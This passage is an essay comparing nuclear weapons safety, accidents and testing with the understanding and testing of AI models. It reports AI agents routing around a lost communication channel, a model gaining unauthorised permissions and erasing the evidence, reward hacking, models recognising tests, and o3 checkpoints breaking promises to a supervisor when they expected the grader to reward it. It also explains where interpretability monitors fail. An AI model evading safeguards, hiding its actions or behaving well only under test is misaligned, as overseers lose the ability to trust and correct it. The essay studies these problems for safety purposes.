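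The Soviet Union had a similar alarm on 26 September 1983, when relations were much worse. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from a new satellite system. The system reported first one American missile launch and eventually five. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think sunlight was the cause. Around the autumn equinox the sun could line up with the satellite and a missile field in Montana, and high clouds there could have reflected light as bright as a missile's exhaust.

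Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, and he told his superiors the alarm was false. Popular accounts probably exaggerate when they credit him with saving the world, since at least three levels of command stood above him and Soviet plans at the time were to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. But Petrov could not know what his superiors would do if he confirmed the warning.

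### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general explanation for such events in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. He argued that two properties make a system prone to accidents. One is complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators expect, often because one part serves several purposes. The other is tight coupling, which means that each step follows the last so quickly that people have no time to stop and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people there usually have time to correct a mistake.

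In a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine into a large one. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from how the system works, even if they are rare. He also warned that extra safeguards can make matters worse, since each adds parts that may interact with the others.

The American false alarms of June 1980 fit this description closely. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructs them minute by minute. To test its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, which was normally zero. Early on 3 June, a faulty 46-cent chip began putting 2s into the message. The Strategic Air Command's display showed 2 missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. Two minutes after the first reading, the command ordered its bomber crews to start their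 engines.

NORAD reported within about three minutes that its sensors had detected nothing. Even so, an officer at the Pentagon called a higher-level conference 24 minutes into the alarm, and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific. Three days later the fault recurred, and the bomber crews started their engines again, although by then everyone knew that the system was producing false messages. The fault had reached the bombers through a feature that NORAD had added to detect faults.

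Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees little. The officers had satellite and radar data showing no attack, but they gave great weight to a display of random numbers because their checklists assumed that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute. Similarly, the bombs fell on Goldsboro because the Air Force was guarding against a surprise attack. The machines failed on their own, but the failures were dangerous because people feared a human enemy.

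The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and compared it with a more hopeful rival. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) describe the two as the prominent sociological schools of thought on safety in organisations. The rival school studied organisations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. The leaders of these organisations put safety first, and the organisations train constantly, keep backups for equipment and people, and learn from mistakes. The rival theorists do not assume that people are always rational, but Sagan, in a passage that *High reliability organizations* (2019) reproduces, says they believe well-designed organisations "can compensate for well-known human frailties".

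Sagan found a long history of close calls in formerly classified archives, even though the American nuclear arsenal should have been a good case for optimists about safety. It had money, discipline and the constant attention of senior officials, and no American weapon has ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion. He argued that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have ended worse during a Soviet missile test or a crisis between the two countries. He also thought officials learned too little because they blamed a cheap chip or a careless technician rather than the design of the system.

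The reliability school can reply that the military learned from the 1979 alarm. NORAD officials had already seen the danger of testing on live computers and asked for a separate test computer, but they were refused the money. After the alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test facility, and *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, judged that this type of false alert should not recur. However, only seven months after the 1979 alarm, the faulty chip caused its own alarms, which separate testing would not have prevented.

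There has never been an accidental nuclear explosion, but that does not settle the dispute. In the late 1960s a review of weapons safety set a limit of one in a million on the yearly risk of such an explosion, for an arsenal of at least ten thousand weapons. If the true risk had been 2 per cent a year, the chance of getting through the 45 years from 1945 to 1990 without an explosion would still have been 0.98⁴⁵, or about 40 per cent. The clean record is therefore consistent both with a risk within the limit and with one 20,000 times higher.

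Close calls and what the engineers knew are more informative. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's specialists found that they could not calculate how unsafe some weapons would be in certain kinds of accident. This favours Sagan, because although a safeguard worked every time, the people in charge could not have known how much they were relying on luck.

### The Doomsday Machine and Perimeter

Kahn's Doomsday Machine is the extreme case of automation. In the version he described in *On Thermonuclear War*, a computer linked to sensors across the United States would set off the device if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. No enemy could hope that the Americans would lose their nerve, so purely as a deterrent, the machine would be better than any threat that a president had to carry out.

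Kahn rejected the doomsday machine because he thought a deterrent also has to be judged by what happens when it fails. If this one failed, whether through an enemy's miscalculation or a fault in the machine, it would kill too many people, and no human would have made the decision. He expected neither superpower to build one. Petrov dismissed his alarm because he asked himself why anyone would attack with so few missiles. Kahn's computer could not have asked that, since it could only check whether the count had reached five.

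The nearest real counterpart is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union developed in the 1980s. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike on Moscow would kill them before they could order retaliation. According to the National Security Archive, the system could be used only under specified conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. A few officers deep in a bunker could then launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

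Perimeter was less extreme than Kahn's machine, since it left the last step to people and would have retaliated against one country rather than destroyed the world. It may even have made a launch on a false warning less likely, because leaders who are sure of retaliation have less reason to act on a doubtful warning. But Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who studied nuclear command systems, was uneasy that so few people held the power to launch and that so much of the process was automated. Iskander Rehman writes in a 2025 Modern War Institute article that Russia reportedly still maintains the system.

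### Locks against people

Weapons designers also worried about people on their own side. A 1959 Sandia study published by the National Security Archive put the chance of a spontaneous nuclear explosion, excluding human error, at one in a hundred million. It treated human behaviour as a separate problem and called for weapons that could withstand sabotage and "impulsive or psychotic actions". The ideas under discussion included a lock and key for the arming switch and a "war-peace" switch behind glass, like a fire alarm.

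As a remedy, the United States adopted the permissive action link, a coded lock built into the weapon. President Kennedy ordered these locks in 1962 for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which sat on allied aircraft with very few American guards. Even someone who has the weapon cannot arm it without the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts.

A permissive action link protects against a thief, a rogue officer or an ally who acts alone, but not against a false alarm, because a president who believed the alarm would send the correct code. Its protection also depends on the people who manage it. Blair said that the Strategic Air Command, which worried about delays in a war, had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force has denied this.

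Protecting a weapon from accidents is a different engineering problem from protecting it from people. To prevent accidents, engineers can require an arming signal that fire, impact or a stray current is very unlikely to produce. For example, if the signal is a pattern of 24 pulses, each either long or short, there are about 16.8 million possible patterns, and a random burst of electricity will almost certainly produce a wrong one. But a thief can steal the correct pattern or try patterns one after another, so engineers also have to keep the pattern secret and limit the number of attempts.

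### Malfunction and evasion

Rehman contrasts AI with the doomsday device, which he calls a "rudimentary object" without a will of its own, and warns that an intelligent system "might outfox its creators". After a faulty chip caused the false alarms of June 1980, NORAD stopped checking its lines with blank warnings and sent ordinary test messages instead. The chip could not look for another way to alarm the bombers, but a capable AI system with a goal may try to get around a safeguard, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they set up a new message board within days of losing the old one.

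Suppose there are 100 possible ways around a set of safeguards, and engineers have a 99 per cent chance of having blocked each one. A random fault that takes one of these routes has a 1 per cent chance of getting through. If the blocks are independent of one another, a system that can try every route has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, of finding one open. The same safeguards therefore provide much less protection against a system that searches for a way through than against a random fault.

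But AI systems search to different degrees, and many of their failures involve no attempt to evade anything. An AI that mistook sunlight for missiles would make the same error as Petrov's satellite system. Podvig suspects that AI in a warning system might differ from older computers only in degree. He worries that officers who doubted an AI's assessment could call NORAD and find that nobody there knew how the system had reached it.

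The AI that drove its boat in circles to collect points is an intermediate case. It may have had no plan to cheat, but it was trained by trying many behaviours and keeping those that scored well, so it was far more likely than a random fault to find the flaw in the scoring. An agent that can write out a plan, test it and revise it is even less like the faulty chip.

Ordinary organisational failures also matter for AI. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda argues that dangerous moments such as the Cuban Missile Crisis came largely from misperception, poor communication and badly run organisations rather than the bomb itself. He concludes that AI developers need a strong safety culture as well as technical work on alignment, and that pressure to release systems quickly will make this difficult. Perrow's theory also applies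 to large groups of AI agents, which interact in unplanned ways and act faster than people can check.

Both schools of accident research nevertheless assume that once people remove the cause of an accident, nothing will deliberately find another way to cause one. Developers of capable AI cannot assume this. They have to plan for an intelligent opponent, as the designers of permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, did. Those designers understood their locks better than a thief was likely to, but AI developers may not have that advantage over a system as good at finding software flaws as Mythos.

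## How well were nuclear weapons understood, and how well is AI understood?

The designers of permissive action links knew how a warhead worked, and defense intellectuals could draw on the same knowledge. They could calculate the distance within which a bomb would flatten houses, or how many missiles an attacker would need to destroy a field of silos. They knew much less about what a nuclear war would do to cities, electronics and the climate. AI developers are uncertain even before they consider the effects of their systems, because they cannot explain how the systems themselves work in comparable detail.

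### What the strategists could calculate

The energy of an explosion spreads through a volume of air, and volume grows with the cube of distance. The distance at which the blast reaches a given pressure therefore grows with the cube root of the bomb's yield, which is the energy it releases:

distance = *k* × yield^(1/3)

The constant *k* depends on the chosen pressure. A bomb with eight times the yield produces that pressure twice as far away. The Hiroshima bomb, with a yield of about 15 kilotons, produced five pounds per square inch, enough to wreck most houses, out to roughly 1.7 kilometres. A one-megaton bomb is about 67 times as powerful but produces the same pressure only about four times as far away, at around 7 kilometres.

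This law affected the design of arsenals. The area destroyed grows with the square of the blast's radius, so an eight-megaton bomb devastates four times as much area as a one-megaton bomb, while eight separate one-megaton bombs devastate eight times as much. A planner who wanted to destroy cities therefore did better with several small warheads than with one large one.

Missile silos posed a different problem, since they are small and very strong, and a warhead has to land close to one to destroy it. Analysts described accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the target within which half the warheads land. They compared it with the lethal radius, the distance within which a given warhead destroys a given silo. If the misses scatter around the target in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that one warhead destroys the silo is

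*P* = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

When the lethal radius equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and the chance is 50 per cent. If engineers halve the CEP, the ratio doubles to 2, the exponent rises to 4, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.0625, or about 94 per cent. To get the same result without better guidance, an attacker would need eight times the yield, because the lethal radius also follows the cube-root law, or four of the original warheads for each silo. This is why American strategists in the 1970s worried so much about better Soviet guidance.

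The formula's answer depends on the accuracy of its inputs. The United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos. If Soviet planners sent one warhead against each, with a 94 per cent chance of destroying it, they could expect about 63 missiles to survive. If the true CEP was a quarter larger than they believed, the chance would fall to 83 per cent and about 170 missiles would survive. The formula also assumes that every warhead works, that explosions do not disturb later warheads, and that no systematic error shifts the whole pattern of impacts to one side. But a strategist who doubted one of these assumptions could name it and calculate how much it mattered.

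### What the calculations missed

Even the physics of nuclear weapons occasionally surprised their designers. On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got about 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would absorb neutrons and produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They assumed that lithium-7, which made up about 60 per cent of the lithium, would contribute almost nothing. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 into helium and tritium and release another neutron. The bomb therefore had far more tritium to fuse than its designers expected, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium around the fuel.

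The distance a blast reaches grows with the cube root of the yield, so two and a half times the expected yield carried the blast only about 36 per cent farther. The radioactive fallout did much more harm. It fell on the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, whose radio operator died that September. The physicists soon understood their mistake and made use of it. Less than a month after the first test, they tested a bomb that ran on ordinary lithium, which is mostly lithium-7 and much cheaper than enriched lithium, and it produced 11 megatons.

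The electromagnetic effects of a nuclear explosion took longer to understand. On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. Physicists had expected an electromagnetic pulse, but this one drove many of their instruments off the scale. In Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, the pulse put out about 300 streetlights, set off burglar alarms and damaged a telephone link. Electrons from the explosion also stayed trapped in the Earth's magnetic field and damaged several satellites, including Telstar, a communications satellite launched the next day.

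Conrad Longmire, a physicist at Los Alamos, explained the pulse the following year. Gamma rays from a high-altitude nuclear explosion knock electrons out of air molecules, and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths in unison, so they emit a single strong burst of radio waves. RAND had calculated whether bombers and missiles would survive a surprise attack without accounting for the possibility that one explosion in space could damage electronics across a continent.

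The omission of fire is stranger, because everyone knew about it. Hiroshima burned, and so did Tokyo in the American incendiary raids of March 1945. Yet in *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the Stanford sociologist Lynn Eden shows that American war planners predicted damage from blast alone for about half a century. She traces this to the Second World War, when the Air Force aimed to hit particular factories with high explosives and built its data, manuals and expertise around blast. After the war it paid for more research on blast because that was what its experts knew how to use. The small group who studied fire had little influence on targeting.

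The planners left fire out because how a city burns depends on the weather and on what its buildings contain, and they wanted to be certain of a minimum level of damage. Eden replies that this argument fails for large weapons, which start so many fires at once that the fires merge and create their own winds, whatever the weather was before. She describes a 300-kiloton bomb exploding over the Pentagon and setting fire to everything within about 3.5 to 4.6 miles. As bombs get larger, the range of their heat also grows faster than the range of their blast. Heat from a point source weakens with the square of distance, so in perfectly clear air its range grows with the square root of the yield. Eight times the yield carries the blast twice as far and the heat up to 2.8 times as far, less whatever the air absorbs. Planners who counted only blast underestimated what each weapon would do, and so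 asked for more weapons than they needed.

The same fires could affect the climate. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke from a nuclear war. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published the first detailed model of the smoke's effects, in the journal *Science*. In their model, smoke from burning cities rose high into the atmosphere and blocked the sun. They calculated that after a 5,000-megaton war, inland temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25 °C, even in summer. They called the result nuclear winter. By then the superpowers had been building nuclear weapons for decades and owned tens of thousands of them.

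Scientists still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a model that included the heat stored in the oceans, and found much milder cooling than earlier studies had. More recent studies have often found more severe cooling. Ruff (2024), writing for the anti-nuclear campaign ICAN in *Nuclear Weapons and Climate Change*, says that a war using 2 per cent of the world's arsenal would bring temperatures down to ice-age levels and devastate agriculture. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos modelled a war between India and Pakistan, and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause such cooling. Much depends on how well cities burn, a subject the war planners had set aside.

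Fallout, electromagnetic pulse, fire and smoke all made nuclear war worse than the strategists' blast calculations suggested. Kahn's table in *On Thermonuclear War* pairs American death tolls with economic recovery times, from one year for 2 million deaths to a century for 160 million. Kahn considered fallout at length, but his table could not account for failed harvests in countries that had not been bombed.

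### Why a model's weights do not explain its behaviour

The designers of the Bravo bomb chose its lithium and could list the reactions they expected from it. When the result didn't match their prediction, they could go back through that list. AI developers have no such list, because training sets the numbers inside a model, called weights, and engineers don't choose individual weights for particular purposes.

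In one sense the developers know everything about the model, because they can read every weight and copy it exactly. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. It combines these lists with its weights through dozens of layers of arithmetic, and the final layer gives a probability for every possible next token. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can repeat the whole calculation.

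This shows what the model does with one text, but not what it would do with others, and nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible texts. If a model recognises 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible texts of only 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The cube-root law covers every bomb with a simple formula because the behaviour of individual air molecules averages out. Researchers have found no similarly simple way to predict a model's behaviour from its weights.

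AI developers do have one kind of law that resembles the strategists' formulas. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, notes that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources spent on training it, have kept predicting performance reasonably well. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted such a law to several hundred models. In their formula, multiplying the number of weights by eight roughly halves the part of a model's error that comes from its being too small. But this formula measures error as the model's average error in predicting the next token of ordinary text. A developer can forecast that before training begins and still not know whether the finished model will cheat on a test. Makrehchi compares AI with nuclear technology in its consequences, "rather than physics", and names opacity as a separate risk because it produces failures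 that nobody thought to look for.

### What researchers can see inside a model

Interpretability is the attempt to work out what happens inside an AI model. Researchers study the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. For years, many hoped to break a whole network down into components that people could understand.

One obstacle is that single neurons, the smallest units of a network, often seemed to serve several unrelated functions. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping groups of neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the activations into cleaner "features". The volume of output is another obstacle. Anthropic's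 *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many related to syntax or word choice.

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the leading teams, had given up near-complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes that goal as still "far out of reach". Sparse autoencoders leave a substantial error that shows no sign of going away. Experiments on a network's parts are hard to interpret, because when researchers disable one part, others often compensate. The team does not rule out that the ambitious approach could work with more time, but it prefers to judge methods by whether they help with a specific task.

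Anthropic's team has now made a similar choice. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim at a full understanding of a network's mechanisms, which has proved difficult, and now favours work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months. It changed partly because models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how they reach their answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on such reasoning, so the next investigation of this kind may have less evidence to use.

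Lindsey finds translating activations into ordinary language tractable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a way to do this with two copies of the model under study. One copy describes an activation in English. The other tries to reconstruct the activation's numbers from that description alone, and training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model took a conversation to be a test without saying so. They checked these findings by other means.

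Auditors have since used these translations to find behaviour that a model's outputs did not explain. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to gain permissions it was not supposed to have, then removed the evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that translations of the model's activations described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. In Bazzani and Mossing's own experiments on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, translations also revealed knowledge that the model could not readily report. When asked for the native language of an essay's author, the model usually answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay.

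Simpler tools also work when researchers know what they are looking for. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal as the model runs. A probe is a small classifier that looks for one pattern in the model's activations. It can warn that a model is probably cheating without explaining how the model came to cheat, much as a Geiger counter is useful to someone who knows no nuclear physics.

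Anthropic already builds monitors on these translation tools and uses them on its deployed models, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools are meant to catch mistakes like the boat-racing AI's, but their own training can lead to the same kind of mistake. It rewards descriptions that contain enough information to identify an activation, and Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that such a description can still be wrong about what the activation does.

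An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this criticism. It tested whether the translations could help a monitor pick out the true account of an activation from rival accounts. The monitor picked the true account in all 320 comparisons when the rivals described other activations, but only 56 to 64 per cent of the time when they were fluent accounts of the same activation containing one to four false claims. Guessing would give 50 per cent. An auditor who wants to know whether a model intended to deceive someone may depend on a single claim in such an account.

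False claims are also common. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the translations contain verifiably false statements about the text a model is reading, at a rate that does not fall as training continues. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the problem by adding a brief final stage of training in which another AI model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used these rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They could also check only claims about the text, which anyone can read, but the claims that matter most in an audit are about what the model was doing with the text.

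Adam Karvonen and colleagues, cited by Bazzani and Mossing, found that several tools that examine activations, including these translations, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change what the model did. This result matters most for the comparison with nuclear strategy because the strategists' formulas were valuable for answering exactly this sort of question, such as what would happen if the yield were eight times larger. Better translation will not supply such answers if activations contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances, as Bazzani and Mossing suggest may be the case.

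Nick Cammarata of Goodfire doubts that networks are so tangled. Cammarata helped to find one of the original examples of superposition in 2019 but now thinks it was a misreading. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a larger open model, have one main job and that only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Cammarata presents the essay's argument as a working hypothesis and acknowledges that its figures depend on where one draws the line between one job and two.

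If Cammarata is right, researchers can study networks directly, and progress could be much faster than the two big laboratories expect. Researchers would still have to work out the behaviour of the whole network from its parts, which the designers of the complex systems Perrow described failed to do for their own systems.

### Is AI risk more like nuclear winter than nuclear war?

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack published the CISAC proposal to compare AI with nuclear winter. They add that the picture of a sudden attack dates from the early Cold War and ignores what researchers learned later. Their examples of a cascade are already under way: disinformation spreads distrust, social media algorithms increase polarisation, and synthetic media make it harder for citizens to agree on what is real.

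Experts spent decades refining their estimates of blast damage while overlooking nuclear winter, which might kill more people through famine than the explosions would. Today's lists of AI dangers may have similar gaps. Nuclear winter would also affect the attacking country and countries that took no part in the war. A government that lost control of a powerful AI could likewise harm its own people and everyone else.

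Nuclear winter is an odd model for the gradual damage in Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack's examples. It would follow a war within weeks, and it is one of the few ways in which nuclear weapons might threaten civilisation as a whole. The comparison therefore gives no reason to think that an AI catastrophe would be slow or mild. It also makes AI look easier to study than it is. Once scientists know how much smoke has risen and how high, they can use the laws of physics to work out a good deal about the cooling, but they have no such laws for how a society responds to disinformation.

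The comparison with nuclear winter is weakest for misaligned AI, because such an AI may try to get around the people containing it, which smoke cannot do. The comparison also places all the uncertainty after the explosion. Scientists who model nuclear winter disagree about the soot and its effect on sunlight, but they take for granted that they know what a warhead is and what it does.

That confidence was mostly justified. Sandia's engineers could not calculate how some weapons would behave in an accident, but when Bravo went wrong, physicists soon found out why. They understood the bomb far better than the effects of a war fought with it. AI developers are uncertain about the consequences of their technology too, and they also lack a theory of how their models work. When a model misbehaves, they can often train the behaviour away without finding out what produced it, and they have no good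 way to estimate how large the next surprise could be. This ignorance does not show that a model is dangerous, because a network that nobody can explain may or may not contain a hidden aim.

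## What could be tested in the nuclear age, and what can be tested in AI?

Developers can run an AI model and watch what it does even when they cannot explain it. They seem better placed in this respect than the defense intellectuals, who could never hold a trial nuclear war. But American engineers did test the bombs themselves repeatedly, and those tests were trustworthy in a way that tests of an AI model may not be.

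### A thousand explosions and no trial war

Between July 1945 and September 1992 the United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, 24 of them jointly with Britain. Physicists measured yields and adjusted their designs. The armed forces put ships, houses, animals and soldiers near the explosions to learn how blast and radiation would affect them. When a test surprised the designers, as Castle Bravo did, they could run another test to check their explanation.

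Nuclear states rarely tested a complete weapon. On 6 May 1962 the submarine *Ethan Allen* fired a Polaris missile whose live warhead exploded over the Pacific, about 1,900 kilometres away. This is the only time the United States has tested a strategic missile as a crew would use it in war, from launch to explosion. A single success is weak evidence of reliability, since even a missile that failed 95 per cent of the time would pass one such test in twenty. A few years later, engineers found that a safety wire inside the Polaris warhead could turn brittle in storage and jam. By later estimates, at least half of the warheads would have failed. The 1962 test could not have revealed this fault because it developed with age.

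Missile accuracy raised a similar problem. The Air Force tested its Minuteman missiles by firing them from California across the Pacific, but in a war they would have flown over the Arctic, where gravity pulls on them slightly differently. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes a long dispute over whether this mattered. Both sides accepted the test results but disagreed about whether the tests were enough like a war.

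Nobody could test nuclear strategy. In *The Wizards of Armageddon*, Kaplan (1983) describes an argument about war plans between an Air Force general and Alain Enthoven, a young economist who had moved from RAND to the Pentagon. Enthoven lost patience and told the general that he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general had. Kaplan relied heavily on interviews, so the wording may not be exact, but it was true that neither man had fought one. This was a good answer to the general's claim of superior experience, but it didn't support Enthoven's own theories, which were also untested.

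The strategists had to rely on models, argument and war games, in which people played the governments. In September 1961, while the Soviet Union was pressing the West over Berlin, Schelling ran a game at Camp David for officials and academics. The players avoided escalation so persistently that the organisers could not start a serious fight. In 1983 the Pentagon held a far larger game, Proud Prophet, at the National War College. Each day the Secretary of Defense discussed the moves by telephone with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to *Proud Prophet and how nuclear wars end*. Schelling had proposed the scenarios, which ranged from small battlefield strikes to attacks meant to kill the enemy's leaders. Paul Bracken, a political scientist who took part, later wrote that attempts to limit the war failed and it ended in an all-out exchange.

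The games support opposite conclusions about whether leaders can control a nuclear crisis, and no real war has shown which was more realistic. Playing more games would not settle it. In 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, published the results of a game about a war over Taiwan that it had run 15 times. Three runs ended in general nuclear war. That does not mean such a conflict has a 20 per cent chance of nuclear war, because the result depends on the scenario, the rules and the players, who knew that nobody would die. A president who believed that missiles were coming might be more careful or more frightened than a player.

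### Why AI looks easier to test

An AI company can test the actual system it is about to sell. It can run the model thousands of times. It can also return the model to an exact earlier point in a task, change one sentence and see whether the model acts differently, whereas historians cannot rerun the Cuban Missile Crisis with one telegram changed.

Developers also build weaker models before stronger ones, and they can save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at successive stages of its training. This lets them watch an unwanted behavior develop and try to correct it while the model is still too weak to do much harm. Nuclear bombs also became more powerful over time, but strategists had no small nuclear wars to study to learn about a large one.

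These advantages let developers attach numbers to a claim that a model is safe. Suppose they run 300 independent trials of an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and the model never does anything seriously wrong. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.0099. The developers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

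A 1% limit on the failure rate is not very low for a widely used product, since a model that handled ten million tasks a day could still fail 100,000 times a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, developers would need about three million clean trials. The trials must also be independent, because 300 slightly different versions of one question provide much less evidence than 300 different questions.

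The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the situations in which people will use the model. The Polaris test violated this assumption, but engineers could have found the fault by testing warheads taken at random from the submarines. A warhead cannot detect that it is being tested, so a brittle wire would jam over the Pacific just as it would over Moscow.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes that remedy unreliable. Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test, but fails at a rate *f* when it takes a situation to be real. If it recognises a share *q* of the tests, its failure rate during testing is (1 − *q*) × *f*. The 300 clean trials limit this product to about 1 per cent, so if the model recognises 90 per cent of the tests, *f* could be as high as about 10 per cent.

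| Share of tests the model recognises | Highest failure rate in apparently real situations that 300 clean trials leave open |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 99% |
| All | No limit |

If the model recognises 99 per cent of the tests, about three of the 300 trials are informative. If it recognises all of them, a million more trials would not help. The example assumes the worst about how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. A model that recognises every test may behave just as well outside them, but the trials cannot show whether it does.

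Developers can also study what a model does for its actual users. They then don't need a test that resembles real use, but they discover any harm only after it has happened.

### Do models recognise tests?

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation about 83 per cent of the time. The figure for people was about 92 per cent. Those models are long out of date, and because the researchers asked them directly, the result shows how well they could recognise evaluations, not how often they did so unprompted.

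Newer models sometimes think about grading unprompted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects examples from system cards, the reports AI companies publish about new models. Anthropic monitored the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that the model was aware of a grader, the automatic process that scores its work, in about 5 per cent of the episodes it sampled. In these cases, neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, so the representation was affecting its behaviour.

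Being aware of a grader in training is not quite the same as recognising a safety test, and 5 per cent of episodes is a small share. That awareness could still matter a great deal if those episodes are the ones that most resemble safety tests.

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, looked for a way to tell whether a model behaves well because its developers want it to or because it expects the grader to reward it. Both motives lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Asking the model, or stating the grader's wishes in the prompt, is unreliable because a capable model may suspect a test. In one exchange they reproduce, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took the difference between the grader's and the user's preferences to be a test and wrote its code in the user's preferred style.

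They instead changed the model's beliefs by training two copies of it, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos, news articles and blog posts. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders insisted on honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool during a coding task, which they could finish only by breaking that promise.

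They tried this on checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. The effect of belief about the grader therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two checkpoints.

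An evaluator who tested only the copy that broke its promise 9 per cent of the time might have called it fairly honest, although its honesty depended on its prediction of what the grader wanted. The late checkpoint was also more capable, which weakens the hope that developers can predict a strong model's behaviour by testing a weak one.

The experiment used checkpoints that the public never used, and safety training might have changed the result. The researchers also ran a broader experiment with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed much less. But the evidence was mixed on two of the four main evaluations. The researchers considered whether later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing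 the documents, and concluded that this did not adequately explain the trend.

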